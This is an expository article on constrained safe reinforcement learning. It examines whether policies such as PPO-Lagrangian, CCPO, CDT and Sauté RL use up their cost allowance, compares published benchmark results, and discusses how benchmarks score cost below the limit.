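### An ordinary policy doesn't know its limit

A PPO-Lagrangian policy receives sensor readings, but not the limit, the multiplier or the cost so far in the episode. If someone changed the limit from 25 to 5 after training, the policy would choose its actions as before. Sootla and colleagues call this a limitation of usual policies, since intuitively the actions should depend on the constraint.

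A network with memory could count its unsafe steps, but doing so would not help it maximize the training objective. At a given multiplier λ, each unsafe step subtracts λ from the reward, whether it is the first of the episode or the hundredth, so past cost does not affect which action is best next.

An internal allowance can't explain why PPO-Lagrangian ends near its cost limit, because the policy doesn't use the limit when choosing actions. The limit influences the network's weights through λ during training.

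### Reward pushes cost up and the multiplier lets it rise

The multiplier explains why cost returns to a particular level, but only reward explains why cost rises. When the multiplier is at its minimum of zero, the agent learns from reward alone, so nothing pushes cost up if unsafe steps bring no reward.

In the Doom benchmark and in the tests with Doggo, researchers retrained the agent with different cost limits, and its cost followed the limit. The policy couldn't observe the limit, so the limit must have affected it through the multiplier.

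Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the role of reward. They trained agents on recorded episodes, without interaction with the environment. For each dataset and limit, they compared the highest return among episodes at or below the limit with the highest return among episodes at or above it. When the second is larger, an agent trained to maximize reward is likely to exceed the limit.

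They then removed the episodes that combined high return with a cost above the limit, so that the most rewarding episodes left were safe. Standard algorithms that ignore cost and use no multiplier had performed poorly on safety when trained on the full data, but became much safer when trained on the reduced data. The test isn't perfectly controlled, because removing those episodes also removes examples of unsafe behavior that the algorithms could copy.

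Policies can incur cost even when the limit allows none. *AutoCost* (2023) describes tests with zero and negative limits. Measured cost can't be below such a limit, so the multiplier never decreases. The negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian and did not help it reach zero violations. The cost that remains when none is allowed probably comes from imperfect control or from randomness in the policy's actions.

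One reason a stricter limit might not help is that the policy update divides by 1 + λ, so raising λ from 9 to 99 only increases the weight on cost from 90% to 99%. CPO, which calculates a new penalty at each update, did respond to stricter limits, reaching nearly zero cost with a limit of −0.1 and zero with −1, but its return fell significantly.

Other training objectives can bring cost close to zero. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) trains a diffusion policy to satisfy a safety condition at every step. The policy's cost peaked within the first 100,000 steps, then stayed low and ended near zero. The paper attributes the low cost to this objective, which it contrasts with the average-cost budget used in augmented Lagrangian methods.

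### Policies that receive a limit after training

A policy can use its cost allowance only if it has some information about that allowance. Several methods give the policy this information as an input, so the user can change the limit after training.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CCPO, a method for training policies that receive the cost limit along with their sensor readings. CCPO collects experience at a few limits and learns to predict return and cost at others. For each limit, it solves for a multiplier and uses it to calculate an improved distribution of actions. It then trains one network to reproduce all of these distributions.

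Experience was collected at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, and the policies were tested at 13 limits from 10 to 70, ten of which were new. The robots either ran between two boundaries or moved in a circle while staying inside a smaller safe region. The table gives the average excess over the limit, counting any cost below the limit as zero excess. The last two columns show ordinary Lagrangian methods with the limit added to the policy's inputs.

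| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lagrangian | DDPG-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 0.59 | 5.32 | 2.81 |
| Car, Circle | 1.60 | 12.18 | 14.48 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.32 | 13.24 | 19.62 |
| Drone, Run | 0.23 | 8.66 | 11.33 |
| Ant, Run | 3.13 | 8.47 | 23.69 |

A policy can evidently learn to respond to its cost limit, but supplying the limit isn't enough. With only three limits in the training data, the ordinary methods did not learn to distinguish one limit from another reliably. Excess cost doesn't measure how much of its allowance CCPO left unused, but Yao and colleagues report that its cost and return changed smoothly with the limit.

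CCPO's policy receives the cost limit as an input, but not how much of it is left. Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) receives both. It is a transformer, a network that processes sequences, and it learns by imitating recorded episodes. At the start of an episode, the user enters a target return and a target cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received from these targets and gives the network what remains.

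With a target cost of 10, CDT's average cost was between 4.5 and 8.8 on five tasks. When Liu and colleagues changed the target, the cost followed it closely and stayed below it, but leveled off for targets higher than any cost in the recorded data. A network trained by imitation has no examples of higher costs to copy, so the leveling off doesn't necessarily show that it learned to avoid them.

How the network is trained determines whether it treats the cost input as an amount to incur or as a ceiling. In the recorded episodes, this input equals the cost incurred over the rest of the episode, so a network that imitates them can learn to produce the stated amount. Liu and colleagues therefore added relabeled episodes. They chose a cost target and a return target too high to reach within it, found the recorded episode with the highest reward within that cost, and labeled it with both targets.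 Some of these episodes incur less cost than their label permits. Without the relabeled episodes, CDT's cost rose to between 13.5 and 18.9, above the limit on every task.

Later tests were less favorable to CDT. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports results for four tasks with the Point robot. CDT's cost was 1.68 and 1.57 times the limit on the two Button tasks, and 0.69 and 1.05 times the limit on the two Circle tasks. CCAC, another method in the comparison, had costs between 1.42 and 4.82 times the limit.

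Sauté RL's policy also observes its remaining allowance. Sootla and colleagues trained it with a limit of 60 and tested it at 40 and 80 by changing only the starting allowance. It performed about as well as policies trained for those limits, but exceeded the limit in a few episodes. It complied better when trained with starting allowances drawn at random between 5 and 100. If the input is scaled so that 60 equals 1, a limit of 80 starts the episode at 1.33, a value the policy never observed when trained only at 60.

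### Whether these policies spend what they have

CDT and Sauté policies come closest to literally using up the cost they are allowed, because they take the remaining allowance as an input when choosing each action. Whether they use all of it depends on the rewards or demonstrations they were trained on.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Kwon, Moeini and colleagues trained networks to imitate a teacher program that is given its remaining cost budget. The teacher explores more when more budget is left. In a grid world with a hidden goal, once the teacher has found the goal, it takes the shortest known cost-free path, however much budget remains. In the velocity tasks, it runs at the fastest speed whose cost fits the budget. A network that imitates the teacher accurately would therefore leave its budget unused in the grid world and use it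 in the velocity tasks.

Kwon and colleagues then tested the networks on unseen tasks with random budgets. Their main imitation method, Safe AD, exceeded its budget in 12% to 36% of episodes on the four navigation and velocity tasks. They also tested CDT, which exceeded its budget in 11% of episodes in the grid world, where it never learned to find the goal, and in 36% on Ant. These results show that giving a network its remaining budget does not guarantee that it will stay within it.

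They also added a multiplier that works after training. It makes actions with high predicted cost less likely, and it rises or falls after each episode according to the measured cost. Updating the multiplier lowered the share of episodes over budget in all five environments, compared with leaving it at zero. On Ant, the share fell from 21% to 18%, but the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger.

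*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate check on each action, because a policy that receives its budget as input may still choose actions whose predicted future cost exceeds the remaining budget.

Even for these policies, the incentive to use up the budget usually comes from reward. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy that observes its remaining budget, and penalizes cost only in episodes that exceed the budget, so staying well below it brings no extra reward. The best policy therefore uses its full allowance when more risk would bring more reward, and otherwise has no reason to.

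### What the cost bought

The value of using the cost allowance depends on the return it brings. Yu and colleagues tested several methods on the velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian, early termination and FOCOPS, which also uses a multiplier. Each entry gives the return, followed by the cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Early termination | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
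| Ant | 3,206 (22.46) | 2,802 (0.23) | 3,184 (14.75) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 (18.72) | 2,447 (3.47) | 2,965 (2.37) |
| Hopper | 962 (13.96) | 1,643 (0.77) | 1,438 (10.13) |
| Walker2d | 2,982 (13.49) | 2,196 (7.63) | 3,117 (8.78) |
| Swimmer | 64.7 (28.02) | 33.0 (24.23) | 53.9 (29.75) |

On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian had a return 404 higher than early termination and took about 22 more unsafe steps per episode, a gain of about 18 units of return per additional unsafe step. Early termination avoided nearly all the cost, but its return was 13% lower. PPO without a constraint had a return of 5,978 at a cost of 958, a gain of only about 3 units for each unsafe step beyond PPO-Lagrangian's.

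These ratios are rough because the policies come from different algorithms. Early termination may have lost some return by shortening practice rather than by avoiding unsafe steps. On Ant, FOCOPS got nearly as much return as PPO-Lagrangian with a third less cost, so a good part of PPO-Lagrangian's cost there added very little return.

On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS matched PPO-Lagrangian's return with about an eighth of its cost. On Hopper, early termination had a higher return and a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's return varied greatly between seeds there, with a standard deviation of 753, so some of its runs probably failed to learn the task well.

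The clearest case is Armament Burden, the Doom task in which an agent delivers weapons without carrying too much weight. These are the results on level 1, where the limit is 50:

| Agent | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 9.68 | 109.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.51 | 52.41 |
| PPO with PID control | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| Human player | 18.60 | 42.83 |
| SDLA | 19.46 | 12.80 |

PPO-Lagrangian settled close to the limit, but SDLA had more than two and a half times the return at a quarter of the cost. The best permitted policy must be at the limit, by the mixing argument, only if every policy that maximizes return exceeds the limit. Unconstrained PPO's cost of 109 doesn't establish this condition. SDLA had twice PPO's return, so PPO was far from maximizing return, and a policy that does maximize it might stay within the limit.

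The best policy might still have a cost of 50 and a higher return than SDLA, or it might have a low cost because light loads let the agent move faster. In either case, being at the limit would not show that PPO-Lagrangian's policy is good, because many poor policies are there too. Mixing SDLA's policy with PPO's to use up the remaining cost allowance would lower return by about 0.1 for each unit of cost added.

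PPO-Lagrangian can get stuck in this way because each update changes the policy only slightly, and the multiplier responds only to cost. Near a cost of 50, the multiplier does not indicate whether a different strategy would earn a higher return at a much lower cost. Once the agent's loads are light enough to meet the limit, the penalty stops growing, and little in training pushes the agent toward a better way of carrying weapons.

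A stronger penalty alone doesn't solve the problem. PPO with a fixed penalty had a cost of only 3.67 on this level, but its return was 5.47. Yu and colleagues took the other methods' results from archived runs, so differences in setup could explain some of SDLA's advantage.

### How benchmarks score unused cost

Under Ji and colleagues' rule for Safety-Gymnasium, a lower cost makes a policy better only while the cost is above the limit. Among policies that meet the limit, the one with the highest return is best. PPO-Lagrangian therefore beats early termination on Ant, and would even if early termination's cost were zero. Liu and colleagues and Yao and colleagues rank policies the same way, and Yu and colleagues highlight the highest return among methods within the limit.

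Ray and colleagues use a different rule for Safety Gym, ranking every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. When two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. If one agent has both a lower return and a lower cost rate, neither dominates. If cost rates on Ant were in the same order as the final costs, this rule would leave PPO-Lagrangian and early termination unranked there, while early termination would rank above PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper.

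But the cost rate is averaged over all of training, so a safer final policy lowers it only slightly. Suppose two runs of 10 million steps are identical until the last million, when one settles at a cost of 25 and the other at 3. Their cost rates differ by only 0.0022, compared with an acceptable rate of 0.025.

Published costs can also depend on the rule used to choose settings. A researcher who tunes an algorithm for the highest return within the limit tends to keep settings that use more of the allowance. Tuning could therefore cause some of the clustering near limits, in addition to any caused by the multiplier.

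### Whether cost below the limit matters

Ray and colleagues argue that the limit is the point where safety saturates, so reducing cost further adds nothing useful. They therefore prefer a constraint to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trades reward against safety and has no standard equivalent of that point.

When the cost limit comes from a real requirement, it is reasonable to argue that an agent that uses its whole allowance is doing what the designer asked. A cost signal can count near misses or brief entries into a generous safety zone, and eliminating the last few may sacrifice useful work without preventing any harm. If lower cost would still matter, the designer can set a lower limit.

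The argument is much harder to apply to the usual limit of 25. Ray and colleagues use that limit for all 18 environments, which include wheeled and legged robots, static hazards and moving objects. Later benchmarks also use 25 when the unsafe event is running too fast. It would be a coincidence if safety saturated at the same count in all of them. The cost function also doesn't change at 25, so the 26th unsafe step counts the same as the 24th.

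Their argument for the cost rate is also a reason against using up the allowed cost. They argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, and therefore prefer to count all costs during training, including those below the limit. The two positions are compatible if the limit is a requirement for the finished policy and the cost rate measures harm along the way. But if unsafe steps below the limit matter during training, they presumably still matter afterward.

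A designer who wants a limit and also values lower cost can include both in the objective:

maximize J_r(π) − μJ_c(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where μ is a fixed price per unsafe step. The total penalty is then μ + λ, so some penalty remains even when λ falls to zero. In the coin example, where each unsafe step brings 0.2 of return, a μ of 0.1 still leaves the best cost at the limit of 25, while a μ of 0.3 makes the careful policy best, at a cost of zero.

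The same penalty μ can also be used to score trained policies. On Ant, the policy trained with early termination scores better than PPO-Lagrangian's if avoiding an unsafe step is worth more than about 18 units of return. On Hopper and Armament Burden, the policy with lower cost also has higher return, so it scores better whatever the penalty. Scoring this way again requires choosing a penalty, but a poor choice of μ can't make a cost above d acceptable.

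### Other optimizers under a risk bound

The mixing argument also applies to systems without neural networks or a multiplier. Suppose a planning system must choose the most useful plan with at most a 0.1% chance of an accident. If an accident has a cost of 1 and no accident has a cost of 0, the chance of an accident equals the average cost, so this is a limit on average cost. If a plan with no risk is worth 10 and a plan with a 1% risk is worth 30, choosing the risky plan one time in ten raises the average value to 12 and brings the risk exactly to the 0.1% limit.

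A system that optimizes well under such a bound therefore tends to approach it, as long as more risk brings more value. If it can't randomize, it may stop short because no single plan falls exactly at the bound. A plan at the bound may also be much worse than a safer one that the system failed to find, as on Armament Burden.

Oscillation and overshoot come from adjusting a penalty after measuring cost, not from the bound itself. A planner that checks each plan against the bound before acting doesn't adjust a penalty this way. Because the check requires access to the bound, the planner can also respond if someone changes the bound, which a PPO-Lagrangian policy can't do.

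The benchmark results also don't show how accurately a system could keep to a bound on rare accidents. A simulated robot takes many unsafe steps in each batch, so the training algorithm can measure its cost directly. A planner has to estimate a 0.1% risk, and if it picks the most valuable plan that appears to meet the bound, it will tend to favor plans whose risk it has underestimated. A bound on each decision also allows much more risk over many decisions. After 1,000 independent decisions with a 0.1% risk each, the chance of at least one accident is 63%.
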